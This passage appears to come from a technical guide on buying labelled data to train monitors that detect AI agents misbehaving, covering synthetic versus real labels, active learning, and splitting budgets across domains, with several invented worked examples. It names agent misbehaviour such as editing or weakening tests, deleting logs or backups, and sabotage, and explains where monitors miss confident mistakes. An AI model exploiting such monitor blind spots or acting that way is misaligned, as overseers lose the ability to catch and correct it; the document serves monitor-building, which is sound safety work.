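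A developer can test this with a set of real cases, most of them set aside for testing. The developer trains one monitor on the existing substitutes, a second on twice as many substitutes, and a third on the existing substitutes plus about 32 real cases. The developer then sets each monitor's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on real harmless cases and counts how many real bad cases each one catches. The table gives invented results for 100 bad test cases, assuming synthetic transcripts cost $1 each.

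| Training data | Extra cost | Bad cases caught | Cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 synthetic | None | 55 | None |
| 4,000 synthetic | $2,000 | 57 | $1,000 |
| 2,000 synthetic and 32 real | $5,500 | 68 | about $420 |

Here the developer should buy real labels, even though each costs 172 times as much as a synthetic label. If doubling the synthetic data had caught ten more cases, at $200 per case, more synthetic data would have been the better purchase.

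Comparing the monitors case by case is better than comparing two separate recall figures because it gives a smaller margin of error. If the monitor with real training data catches 16 cases that the original misses, and misses 3 that the original catches, its net gain of 13 has a margin of error of about 8, so the gain is probably real. If the monitor with twice the synthetic data gains 5 cases and loses 3, its net gain of 2 has a margin of about 6 and could easily be chance.

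Many developers will have far fewer than 100 real bad cases. They can run the same comparison in the most similar domain that has enough, using the same generator to write the synthetic cases. This tests the generator outside the target domain, but a generator that fails in the similar domain is unlikely to do better in the target one.

If no similar setting has real bad cases, the developer can still use real harmless ones. Running the monitor on them shows how many false alarms it raises. The developer can also train a separate classifier to tell real harmless transcripts from synthetic harmless ones. An AUROC near 1 means the generator leaves recognisable marks. In that case, the developer shouldn't train a monitor on only synthetic bad cases and real harmless ones, because the monitor could separate them by those marks alone. Adding harmless transcripts from the same generator removes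 that shortcut.

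## Letting a model choose the next cases to label

After a few weeks of internal testing, a developer may have 500,000 real transcripts and money to label 2,000 of them. If nearly all are harmless, a random 2,000 will contain few bad cases. Active learning instead uses the current monitor's scores to choose which unlabelled cases to label next.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, set out the procedure for reward models, and it works the same way for monitors:

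1. Train a monitor on the labels bought so far.
2. Score every case in a pool of unlabelled ones.
3. Use a selection rule to pick a batch, such as 200 cases.
4. Have annotators label the batch, then add it to the training set.
5. Repeat until the money runs out.

Methods differ mainly in step 3.

### Uncertainty, diversity and information

Uncertainty sampling picks the cases the monitor is least certain about. The usual measure is entropy, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the monitor's score. Entropy is 0.69 at a score of 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99. Some researchers instead use the margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes. With only two classes, the two measures pick the same cases. Both rate each case separately, so 200 near-copies of one confusing transcript can fill a batch.

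Diversity sampling chooses cases that cover the pool, without using the scores. A developer can group similar transcripts into clusters and label a few from each. Another version represents each case as a vector *x*, such as its activations, and picks the batch with the largest determinant |Σ *xx*ᵀ|. The determinant is large when the vectors are long and point in different directions. But many of the labels go to cases the monitor already gets right.

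The third approach estimates how much each label would tell the developer about the monitor's weights. Shen and colleagues worked this out for reward models, which learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses, A and B, and says which is better. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a reward *r* and sets the chance that the annotator prefers A at

*P*(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

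This is the Rasch formula for question difficulty, with two rewards in place of ability and difficulty. If the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, the chance depends only on the weights and on *x*, the difference between the two responses' features.

With a single weight, one comparison contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*x*² to the Fisher information, and the variance of the estimated weight is roughly one over the total. If *x* is 2 and the annotator is equally likely to prefer either response (*p* = 0.5), each comparison contributes 1, so 25 of them give a standard error of 0.2. If *p* is 0.95, each contributes only 0.19, and the same 25 comparisons give a standard error of 0.46. Shen and colleagues point out that comparing a chess champion with a beginner is similarly uninformative, because the result is nearly certain in advance.

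With many weights, the information becomes a matrix, Σ *p*(1 − *p*)*xx*ᵀ. D-optimal design picks the batch that maximises the determinant of this matrix, which tends to select cases that are different from one another and hard to predict. The same formula applies to a probe trained on good and bad labels, where *x* is the activations of one case and *p* is the probe's score for that case.

In an invented example, a monitor uses two signals, one for edited tests and one for deleted logs. So far it has learned a weight of 0 for edited tests and 1 for deleted logs. The developer can afford two labels.

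| Transcript | Edited tests | Deleted logs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0.99 |

For two cases with two signals each, the D-optimal determinant is the product of their *p*(1 − *p*) values times (*x*₁*y*₂ − *x*₂*y*₁)², where *x* and *y* are the cases' signal vectors. For A and C it is 0.25 × 0.105 × 2², or 0.105. The diversity determinant leaves out the *p*(1 − *p*) values.

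| Pair | Total entropy | Diversity determinant | D-optimal determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | **1.39** | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| A and C | 1.06 | 4 | **0.105** |
| A and D | 0.73 | **25** | 0.042 |

Uncertainty sampling selects A and B, which are nearly identical transcripts. Diversity sampling selects A and D, although the monitor's prediction for D is already nearly certain. D-optimal design selects A and C.

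### When a threshold rule is optimal

Learning the weights precisely is only useful if it leads to fewer mistakes. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Classification-risk-optimal label acquisition*, derive the value of a label from its effect on the error rate. For a case with features *y*, the value is

*ψ*(*y*) = tr[*H* *I*⁻¹ *J*(*y*) *I*⁻¹]

Here *J*(*y*) is the information this label would add, *I* is the information the whole labelling plan provides, and *H* measures how much an error in each weight moves the boundary between the classes. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. A label is valuable if it adds information about weights that are still uncertain and that affect the boundary.

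They prove that the best plan is then to label every case whose value is above a threshold and none whose value is below it, with the threshold set so that the labels use up the budget. The plan needs a random choice only if a group of cases falls exactly at the threshold. The proof assumes that the classifier has the right mathematical form and that the data can determine all its weights. It also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the pool, which a developer preparing for distribution shift can't rely on.

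The threshold applies to *ψ*, which can rank cases very differently from uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, the true boundary is the line *y*₁ = 0, and the value of a label is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + *y*₂²). A case at (0, 0) has a score of 0.5 and a relative value of 0.25. With a weight of 1 on *y*₁, a case at (1, 2) has a score of 0.73 but a relative value of 0.98, nearly four times as much. Cases far along the boundary show how it tilts, just as two distant points fix a line's direction better than two close ones. Ranking by uncertainty is optimal only under special conditions, such as when every label informs the same weights in the same proportions and the amount of information rises with uncertainty.

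When labels differ in price, the threshold applies to value per dollar. If labeling a long agent transcript is worth 5 units and costs $172, it gives about 0.03 units per dollar. Labeling a short prompt that is worth 0.1 units and costs $1 gives 0.1 units per dollar, so the developer should buy the prompt's label first.

The value depends on quantities that have to be estimated from labelled data, so Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan use a small pilot to estimate them. On satellite images with six classes, their rule had a lower average error than a rule based on information alone at every budget they tried. But it didn't always beat entropy or margin, and the differences shrank as the number of labels grew, so the practical case for replacing a simple rule with this one is weak.

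Their theory also counts every mistake equally. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.9 doesn't need more precision around 0.5, so the developer should measure uncertainty from the alarm threshold. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, offer a rule that adapts easily. It picks the case with the largest value of

(half-width of the confidence interval) − (distance from the boundary)

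Suppose one case has an estimate of 2 ± 1.5 and another 0.1 ± 0.5, with the boundary at zero. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole interval lies above zero, so its value is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The second has a value of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it gets the label. In a simple case with nine easy comparisons and one near-tie, ignoring constants and logarithms, this rule needs on the order of 110 labels, while a rule that only narrows intervals needs about 1,000. A developer can approximate the intervals for a monitor by training several copies on different random subsets of the labels and measuring how far their scores spread.

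### Earlier results on moderation and reasoning

Content moderation has the same problem of rare bad cases. When OpenAI built its moderation classifier, only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined three ways of selecting text to label: at random, from cases scoring above a threshold, and from cases scoring closest to 0.5.

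They compared this mixture with purely random selection, training one classifier with each. Both classifiers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and went through three rounds of labelling. In each round, the current classifier scored 500,000 samples of real traffic, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them.

| Content | Share of random samples | Share of selected samples |
|---|---|---|
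| Any undesired category | 3.4% | about 40% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% |

A batch of 2,000 selected samples would contain about 13 hateful threats, while a random batch would usually contain one or none. The classifier trained on selected samples also improved more in every category. But if the validation set of about 5,500 examples was a random sample, it contained only about two hateful threats, so the result for that category means little. Markov and colleagues didn't test the two non-random methods separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

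When bad cases are very rare, labeling the cases a model scores highest may be more useful than labeling the ones it is uncertain about. In *Improving traffic sign recognition by active search* (2021), Jaghouar, Gustafsson and colleagues trained an image classifier with a single example of a rare sign, then sorted unlabeled images by their estimated probability of showing it. The probabilities were usually low, but the top of the list still contained many of the rare signs. Starting from one synthetic example worked about as well. A developer could use a few generated transcripts of bad cases to start a search for real ones.

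Even so, some rare subcategories at OpenAI had very few examples after several rounds. The developers used a language model to write similar examples based on the ones they had, then sent the new examples to annotators.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) reported a large gain from labeling a different sort of case. The researchers trained reward models to judge each step of a maths solution. When they chose solutions for people to label, they preferred ones that the current reward model rated highly but that reached the wrong final answer. The reward model was almost certainly wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions.

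Lightman and colleagues used their largest reward model to label data for smaller ones, because human labels were too expensive for a controlled test. A small selector model scored how convincing each of 1,000 solutions per problem was. Of those chosen for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong solutions, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. By comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, they estimated that this was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. The model trained on the largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, performed slightly below its fitted line. They suggest that taking a fifth of the pool left less room to be selective.

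They also tried retraining the selector between rounds, as the standard loop does. The process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the final reward models were no better. Most of the 2.6-fold gain may therefore come from a single good selection.

Later studies report similar reductions in labeling. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* picked the solutions its model was most uncertain about and matched training on the full dataset with half the labels, which a reasoning model supplied. In *General Hazard Detection* (2026), classifiers of safety violations at construction sites and warehouses needed 65% to 73% fewer manual labels than full fine-tuning. But a comparison with the full dataset doesn't show that selection caused the reduction. Sreedhar and colleagues nearly matched a full safety dataset with 500 examples picked at random. A developer needs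 a comparison with a random sample of the same size.

### Recent results on reward models

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless responses, using features from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a rule chose 125 to 1,000 comparisons to label from about 20,000. The two versions of D-optimal design gave the best results for a given number of labels, and their results varied less between runs than those of the other rules. Both versions also did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, while the other rules showed no clear trend.

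The labels came from existing reward models instead of people, and the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The study therefore provides little evidence about distribution shift or annotators who make mistakes on difficult comparisons.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that, for training a language model to write better answers, active selection matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels. The 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by their best rules beat 60,000 random ones. But reward models, which are closer to monitors, needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the whole dataset without active selection.

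For every prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two, and a model judged which was better. The table shows how much the dataset from each rule improved a reward model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

| Pair selected for each prompt | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 |
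| One probably good and one probably bad response (DRTS) | 0.312 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 0.297 |
| Random | 0.278 |
| Two probably good responses (MaxMinLCB) | 0.230 |
| Two probably good responses (DTS) | 0.224 |

Choosing cases purely by uncertainty did no better than choosing at random by the study's own standard, and the two rules that favour the best responses did clearly worse. Two good answers are hard to tell apart, so the label is often close to random, while comparing a good answer with a bad one gives a clearer label. This seems to conflict with Zhao and Jun, who favour near-ties, but they assume that the reward model has the right form and that enough labels will settle each comparison. With a noisy judge and one label per pair, a model can learn more from clearer cases. For monitors, this is a reason to limit how much of a batch goes to cases that annotators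 can't settle.

The least favourable evidence for active selection comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It compared active with random selection in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The active method picked prompts on which the model's answers had high entropy, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. It gave no consistent improvement across several judges and four models of up to 7 billion parameters, and it made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

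Active selection did help Gemma-2B, a fragile model. Training it for harmlessness on randomly chosen comparisons lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 to 12 percentage points under two of the judges, though results varied hugely between runs. With active selection, its accuracy barely changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, and they trained generative models rather than classifiers. The model being trained had just written every response in their pools, so it could learn from almost any comparison. In a monitor's pool of agent transcripts, most random labels only confirm that a harmless transcript is harmless. That difference probably explains much of the gap between their result and OpenAI's. The 20-fold delay also matters less when a label costs $172 than when a model supplies it almost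 for free.

None of these studies tested active learning on a monitor for deception or sabotage. When Mallen and Belrose sent the most uncertain cases to experts, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

### Cases that no ranking will find

A selection rule can only rank cases that are already in the pool. If the pool contains only chat conversations, no rule will pick a transcript of a coding agent deleting a backup. The monitor may improve with every round of labeling and still be useless on coding agents, and its scores will not show the gap. Collecting transcripts from a new setting can therefore be a better use of money than improving how the existing ones are ranked.

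A model choosing cases to label can miss important ones even when they are in the pool. The MOOD classifier of Feng and colleagues caught none of the insecure code at its alarm threshold. A monitor that gives such code a score of 0.01 ranks it among the least uncertain and least suspicious cases. D-optimal design gives the code some weight for being different, but multiplies that weight by 0.01 × 0.99, about a twenty-fifth of the factor for a score of 0.5. More rounds don't help, because the monitor never receives the labels that would correct it.

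Random sampling can find confident mistakes, but only if they are common enough. Suppose that 50 transcripts in a pool of 100,000 contain weakened tests and that the monitor scores all of them near zero. A random sample of 2,000 would contain one of them on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. If the developer instead divides the pool into 100 clusters and labels 20 transcripts from each, the result depends on how the 50 are distributed among the clusters. If all 50 fall in a cluster of 200, the developer would find about five on average.

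Information from outside the monitor can improve the selection further. Lightman and colleagues found their reward model's confident mistakes by checking final answers, which didn't depend on the model's scores. Similarly, a developer could have a program list every transcript in which an agent changed a test file, then send annotators the ones the monitor scored lowest.

Another approach is to look for unfamiliar cases, for instance with the Mahalanobis distance that Feng and colleagues used. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) found with images that the most unfamiliar cases are not necessarily the best ones to label. The study started with a classifier trained on ten classes of ordinary photographs. The unlabelled pool was 30% similar photographs, 40% corrupted photographs of the same classes and 30% pictures of textures, which belonged to none of the classes. The classifier had to recognise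 the corrupted photographs and reject the textures. *AHA* compared three ways of choosing 500 images to label.

| Images labelled | Textures among the 500 | Accuracy on corrupted photographs | Textures mistaken for familiar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most unfamiliar | 413 | 85.4% | 8.5% |
| Near the edge of the familiar data | 170 | 87.6% | 9.5% |
| Where known classes and textures mix | 264 | 88.8% | 4.7% |

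The most unfamiliar images were nearly all textures, so labelling them taught the classifier little about corrupted photographs. The best images to label were around the level of unfamiliarity at which an image was about equally likely to be a texture or to belong to a known class. Bai and colleagues found this level by labelling a few images at different places in the unfamiliarity ranking and using those labels to narrow the search. They then labelled equal numbers of images on either side of it.

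For a monitor, a corrupted photograph is like a known type of misbehaviour in a new format, and a texture is like a case outside the existing categories. The most unfamiliar transcripts could all be harmless conversations in Swahili, and only a few of those need labels. No one has tested whether the crossover works as well for transcripts.

Some gaps appear only when the system makes mistakes in use. *SIMILAR* (2021), a study of active learning for images, gives the example of a detector that keeps missing bicycles at night during a test deployment. The paper suggests choosing a diverse sample until such a pattern appears. Choosing cases from live traffic likewise extends the pool, but only after launch.

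### Waiting time and skewed samples

Active learning makes annotators wait between batches while the developer retrains the monitor and scores the pool, whereas they can label a random sample all at once. If one team needs a week for each batch of 200, five rounds take at least five weeks, while five teams could label 1,000 random cases in one week. The developer may also have to keep specialists available between rounds. Retraining is rarely the slowest step for small models. Shen and colleagues needed only a few minutes with 10,000 labels. Scoring the pool with a probe takes little compute if the developer has stored the activations, but scoring it with a large text monitor takes much more.

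The selected cases also misrepresent ordinary use. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad cases and flags 5% of harmless ones. Its alarms would be real 92% of the time in OpenAI's selected samples, where about 40% of cases were bad, but only 39% of the time in the random samples, where 3.4% were bad. Correcting for the share of bad cases isn't enough, because the selection rule also picks unusually difficult cases and leaves out others. The developer needs a separate test set and should set the alarm threshold on cases that the monitor didn't choose.

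Adaptive selection also weakens statistical guarantees. The confidence intervals that Zhao and Jun use are valid only if earlier labels didn't influence which cases came next. The version of their method with a full guarantee therefore ends by collecting fresh labels for the chosen cases and training the final model only on those new labels. Few developers could afford to label everything twice, but without fresh labels, the error bars from an active-learning run may be too narrow.

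A skewed sample may also be less useful for the next monitor. Lightman and colleagues decided against training another type of reward model on their selected solutions alone because so many of those solutions were wrong. When a developer retrains a probe for a new model, the old labels may still be correct, but they cover cases the developer chose to fix the previous probe's mistakes, and the new probe may make different mistakes.

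### Mixing selected and random cases

In the first round, the developer should sample at random within each domain and kind, and add any suspicious cases that a program or keyword search can find. The monitor's scores mean little until it has been trained on a few examples of each kind. Random sampling is also better when labels are cheap, bad cases are common in the pool, or the developer can't wait for several rounds.

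Active learning is most promising when the pool is large, bad cases are rare, labels are expensive and the monitor already ranks cases better than chance. Even then, the developer should buy only part of each batch this way. An invented split of 200 labels might look like this:

| Labels | How to choose them | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | At random within each domain and kind | Finding confident mistakes |
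| 60 | Highest scores | Finding more bad cases and convincing false alarms |
| 50 | Near the alarm threshold, without near-duplicates | Improving the decisions that are hardest to call |
| 30 | Unfamiliar cases around the crossover | Finding new formats and new kinds |

No experiment supports these exact shares, though OpenAI used a similar mixture and adjusted it as the traffic and its weakest categories changed. If the highest-scoring transcripts are nearly all true positives of the same kind, the developer should move those labels elsewhere. If the random cases reveal a bad transcript with a very low score, the developer should search the pool for others like it before the next round.

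The developer can check whether selection is worth the trouble by buying one random batch and one selected batch of equal size in the second round. The developer then trains two monitors, each on the first-round labels plus one of the batches, and compares them on the same independent test set. At $172 a label, a random batch of 200 costs $34,400, but those labels can still go into the final training set. If the two monitors catch about the same number of bad cases at the same false-positive rate, the developer should choose the remaining cases at random and have annotators label them all in one round.

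## Dividing the money when the deployment mix is unknown

Once the developer knows roughly what a label costs in each domain and how quickly more labels reduce error, they can derive a rule for dividing the budget from each of the two aims set out at the start, a low weighted average error and a low error in the worst domain. The two rules can lead to very different purchases.

### The two rules

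Suppose that the error in domain *d* falls with the number of labels as

*L*(*d*) = *b*(*d*) × *n*(*d*)^(−*β*)

Harder domains have a larger *b*(*d*), and *β* sets how quickly the error falls as labels are added. If *β* is 1/2, halving the error takes four times as many labels. When *n* is well above the half-gain size, Checkervarty's learning curves approach this form, with *k* in place of *β*.

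As before, *q*(*d*) is a domain's guessed weight and *c*(*d*) its price per label. One more label lowers the weighted error by about *β* × *q*(*d*) × *b*(*d*) × *n*(*d*)^(−*β*−1), and dividing by *c*(*d*) gives the reduction per dollar. If a dollar did more good in one domain than in another, moving money there would lower the average. At the best split, the last dollar therefore does equal good everywhere, which gives

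*n*(*d*) ∝ (*q*(*d*) × *b*(*d*) / *c*(*d*))^(1/(1+*β*))

The developer scales these numbers up until they use the whole budget.

In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) derive the same rule for labels that all cost the same. They point out that rare groups should often get more than their proportional share of the labels even when only average error matters, because the first labels in a group reduce its error most. For example, if *β* is 1/2 and two domains are equally hard and equally expensive to label, the one with 10% of the weight gets 19% of the labels.

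For the worst-case rule, the developer moves money into the domain with the highest error until all the errors are equal. If *t* is that common error, then

*n*(*d*) = (*b*(*d*) / *t*)^(1/*β*)

and the budget determines *t*. Prices affect how many labels the developer can afford in total but not the ratio between domains.

### A $30,000 example

In an invented example, a developer has $30,000 to spend on labels in two domains with the same *b*, and *β* is 1/2. One domain has a weight of 0.9 and uses ordinary labels, which cost $5 each. The other has a weight of 0.1 and uses expert labels, which cost $150 each.

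Under the average rule, 0.9/5 is 0.18 for ordinary labels and 0.1/150 is 0.00067 for expert labels. Raising both to the power 2/3 gives 0.319 and 0.0076, so the developer should buy about 42 ordinary labels for each expert one. Under the worst-case rule, the developer buys equal numbers of each, at $155 a pair.

| | Average rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 3,490 | 194 |
| Expert labels | 84 | 194 |
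| Money spent on expert labels | $12,500 | $29,000 |
| Error in the ordinary domain | 0.017*b* | 0.072*b* |
| Error in the expert domain | 0.109*b* | 0.072*b* |
| Weighted average error | 0.026*b* | 0.072*b* |

The worst-case rule lowers the worst error by a third but nearly triples the average error. The average rule would also give 194 of each if the expert domain had 97% of the weight. With only 10% of cases in that domain, that weight means treating an error there as 270 times as serious as one in the ordinary domain.

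The example leaves out the fixed cost of opening a domain. If opening the expert domain cost $20,000, the remaining $10,000 would give an average error of 0.045*b* at best. Spending all $30,000 on ordinary labels would be better unless the monitor's error in the unopened domain exceeded 0.34*b*. The developer can measure that error on a few test cases before deciding.

### How transfer changes the split

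So far, we have assumed that labels in one domain don't help in the other. Suppose instead that a label in either domain counts as a small fraction of a label in the other.

| Value of a label in the other domain | Average rule: ordinary and expert labels | Average error | Worst-case rule: ordinary and expert labels | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,490 and 84 | 0.026*b* | 194 and 194 | 0.072*b* |
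| 1% of a label | 4,740 and 42 | 0.024*b* | 194 and 194 | 0.072*b* |
| 2% of a label | 6,000 and 0 | 0.021*b* | 194 and 194 | 0.071*b* |
| 5% of a label | 6,000 and 0 | 0.017*b* | 6,000 and 0 | 0.058*b* |

An expert label costs the same as 30 ordinary ones. Once an ordinary label reduces error in the expert domain by more than a thirtieth as much as an expert label does, ordinary labels are the cheaper way to reduce that error. Under the average rule, expert labels stop being worth buying at an even lower threshold, because ordinary labels also reduce error in the domain with most of the weight.

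In practice, transfer usually levels off, as it did between Checkervarty's instruction kinds. If ordinary labels alone could never bring the expert domain's error below 0.08*b*, buying 194 ordinary and 194 expert labels would still give a lower worst error. A developer who sees strong transfer from the first few hundred ordinary labels should check that it continues before deciding not to buy expert labels.

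Rolf and colleagues describe transfer between groups with a formula in which each group's error has three parts. One shrinks with the group's own labels, one shrinks with the total number of labels, and one never shrinks. Their example is a linear model whose groups share the same weights but have different baselines. Labels from any group help estimate the weights, but only a group's own labels help estimate its baseline. Similarly, two domains might share the signs of misbehaviour but differ in how suspicious their harmless traffic looks.

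If all labels cost the same, the part that depends on the total number of labels doesn't affect the best split. If prices differ, that part shifts the best split toward cheaper labels, because the same money buys more of them.

The formula assumes that extra data never hurts, but one of their experiments contradicts this. They trained a skin lesion classifier on images pooled from several studies. Leaving out the largest study, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, raised the AUROC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

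In some datasets the split hardly matters. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that the separability of groups in a model's internal representation predicts how much a group's share of the training data affects performance on that group. This finding could help a developer decide which splits to test, but Checkervarty's similar-looking activations are a reason to test transfer directly as well.

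### When the domain is known only after labelling

A developer can't always order labels by domain, because a batch of agent transcripts may contain several kinds of case, and only an annotator who reads them can tell which. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) works out how to buy from such mixed sources.

In one example, a researcher has $1,000 to estimate the average body-mass index in a state where 25% of adults are active and 75% are inactive. A measurement costs $1 at an urban clinic, where 80% of people are active, and $2 at a rural clinic, where the mix matches the state's. The researcher learns whether someone is active only after paying for the measurement.

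They choose the purchase with the largest effective sample size:

*N* / Σ (*q*(*g*)² / *p*(*g*))

Here *N* is the number of measurements, *q*(*g*) is a group's share of the target population, and *p*(*g*) is its share of the sample. The sum is 1 when the shares match and larger otherwise. Spending the whole budget at the urban clinic buys 1,000 measurements with an effective size of 346, while spending it all at the rural clinic buys 500 with an effective size of 500. The best purchase is 152 urban and 424 rural measurements, with an effective size of 529, so matching the target mix exactly is not quite optimal.

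The researcher must average within each group, then weight the groups by their true shares, because the raw average would be biased. Harding and colleagues prove that this plan is essentially optimal for estimating averages, but their upper and lower bounds for classifiers do not match. They also assume that people in the same group are alike whichever clinic they come from. For monitors, this assumption would fail if fraud in one company's chats looked different from fraud in another's.

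### Buying from whichever domain is worst

The worst-case rule needs values of *b* and *β*, which the developer may not have. The theory of learning from several distributions instead lets the developer discover the difficult domains along the way. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2022), in *On-Demand Sampling*, give the main result. Suppose there are *K* domains and *M* candidate classifiers, and the developer wants a worst-domain error within *ε* of the best possible, with at most a probability *δ* of failing. Up to constants, the number of labels needed is

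- fixed numbers per domain: (*K* ln *M* + *K* ln(*K*/*δ*)) / *ε*²
- buying on demand: (ln *M* + *K* ln(*K*/*δ*)) / *ε*²

Buying on demand needs fewer labels because the ln *M* term, which comes from choosing among the classifiers, enters the total only once instead of once per domain, as it does with fixed numbers. If ln *M* is 100, *K* is 20 and *δ* is 0.05, the numerators are about 2,120 for fixed numbers and 220 on demand, so buying on demand needs about a tenth as many labels. If ln *M* is only 5, the saving is less than half. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general.

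The method treats learning as a game between two players, one choosing classifiers and the other choosing domains. After each step, the second player multiplies each domain's weight by e^(*η* × loss), where *η* is a step size, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If three domains start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, a step with *η* = 1 changes their weights to about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.43. The next label is more likely to come from the third domain. The method also takes one label from every domain at intervals and reuses it for *K* steps, so checking all the domains takes fewer labels.

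These bounds describe how the number of labels grows, but they are useless for setting a budget. With the figures above and an *ε* of 0.05, the published algorithm would use about 147 million labels. The bounds also assume every label costs the same, although the 30-fold price difference had a large effect in the $30,000 example.

In *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023), Zhang, Zhan and colleagues extended the result to infinite families of classifiers. They measured a family's flexibility by its VC dimension, *v*, the largest number of cases that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Their method needs about (*v* + *K*)/*ε*² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reached nearly the same bound at about the same time.

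The method of Zhang and colleagues produces a randomised classifier, which picks one of several trained classifiers for each case. A developer who wants to deploy a single fixed monitor may lose the saving, because Zhang and colleagues prove that finding one fixed classifier from the same family can take about *vK*/*ε*² labels. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao offer a majority vote over the trained classifiers as an alternative, but they guarantee only that its worst-domain error is at most about twice the best possible.

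### How many rounds it takes

Like active learning, buying labels on demand takes several rounds, and many of the original algorithms need a lot of them. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) found in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* that a few rounds can be enough when some classifier in the family makes no mistakes. In that case, the total is about *vK*/*ε* labels with one round, *v*√*K*/*ε* with three, and (*v* + *K*)/*ε* with about log *K*. When no classifier is perfect, about √*K* rounds are enough to reach the best known total.

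Their proof uses a case that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that 89 of 100 domains need 10 labels each, ten need 100 and one needs 1,000, but the developer doesn't know which is which. Three rounds could go as follows:

1. Buy 10 labels in every domain, for a total of 1,000. The monitor now works in 89 of them.
2. Buy 100 in each of the other 11, for a total of 1,100. The monitor now works in all but one.
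3. Buy 1,000 in the last domain.

This takes 3,100 labels. A developer with only one round would have to buy 1,000 in every domain, or 100,000 in total. Two rounds would take at least 11,000. The example assumes no transfer and that the developer can tell when a domain needs no more labels. Even so, it is a strong reason to split a purchase into three rounds.

Always buying labels from the domain that currently looks worst can go wrong, because an error measured on a few labels may be far from the true one. The method in *Adaptive Data Collection for Robust Learning Across Multiple Distributions* (Zang, Turkcan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an uncertainty margin to each domain's estimated loss and selects the domain with the highest total. The margin is proportional to √(ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the round and *n* is the number of labels in the domain. With one choice of constants,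 a domain with a loss of 0.30 and 200 labels scores 0.36 in round 20. A domain with a loss of 0.25 but only 20 labels scores 0.44, so it gets the next batch.

This rule is provably close to optimal over many rounds when the loss has a simple convex shape. It matched or beat random selection and several active-learning methods on image tasks, including vehicle detection at a city intersection.

A developer can apply the same idea to existing labels, without buying new ones, by drawing more training examples from the domains where the monitor does worst. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao tested this on three standard datasets. With standard settings, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60% to 86% on bird photographs and from 41% to 89% on celebrity faces, compared with ordinary training. On a language task it gained only four points, and when they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy on that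 task fell from 66% to 43%. Rolf and colleagues found that reweighting helps most when a group has very few examples, but helps less than collecting the right mix from the start.

### Fitting a curve to each slice

The developer can also estimate the curves and apply the rules to them. In *Slice Tuner*, Tae and Whang (2020) did this for slices of a dataset, such as images of one type of clothing. They trained models on random subsets of different sizes, measured the loss on every slice and fitted a power law to each slice's losses. An optimiser then chose how much data to buy for each slice, minimising the total predicted loss plus *λ* times a penalty for slices with above-average loss. A *λ* of 0 gives an average rule that weights every slice equally, and larger values move money towards the worst slices.

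To save computation, Slice Tuner shrinks all the slices by the same fraction at once, so each training run gives a point on every curve. It also refits the curves after each batch and limits how unbalanced a batch can make the data. For example, if two slices have 10 examples each and the plan is to buy 10 and 40 more, the ratio between their sizes would rise from 1 to 2.5. With a limit of 2, Slice Tuner buys only 5 and 20 before refitting.

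The table compares it with buying the same number of examples for every slice. The unevenness is the average difference between a slice's loss and the overall loss.

| Dataset | Loss, equal purchases | Loss, Slice Tuner | Unevenness, equal purchases | Unevenness, Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
| Clothing and digits | 0.240 | 0.235 | 0.182 | 0.147 |
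| Faces | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Census records | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

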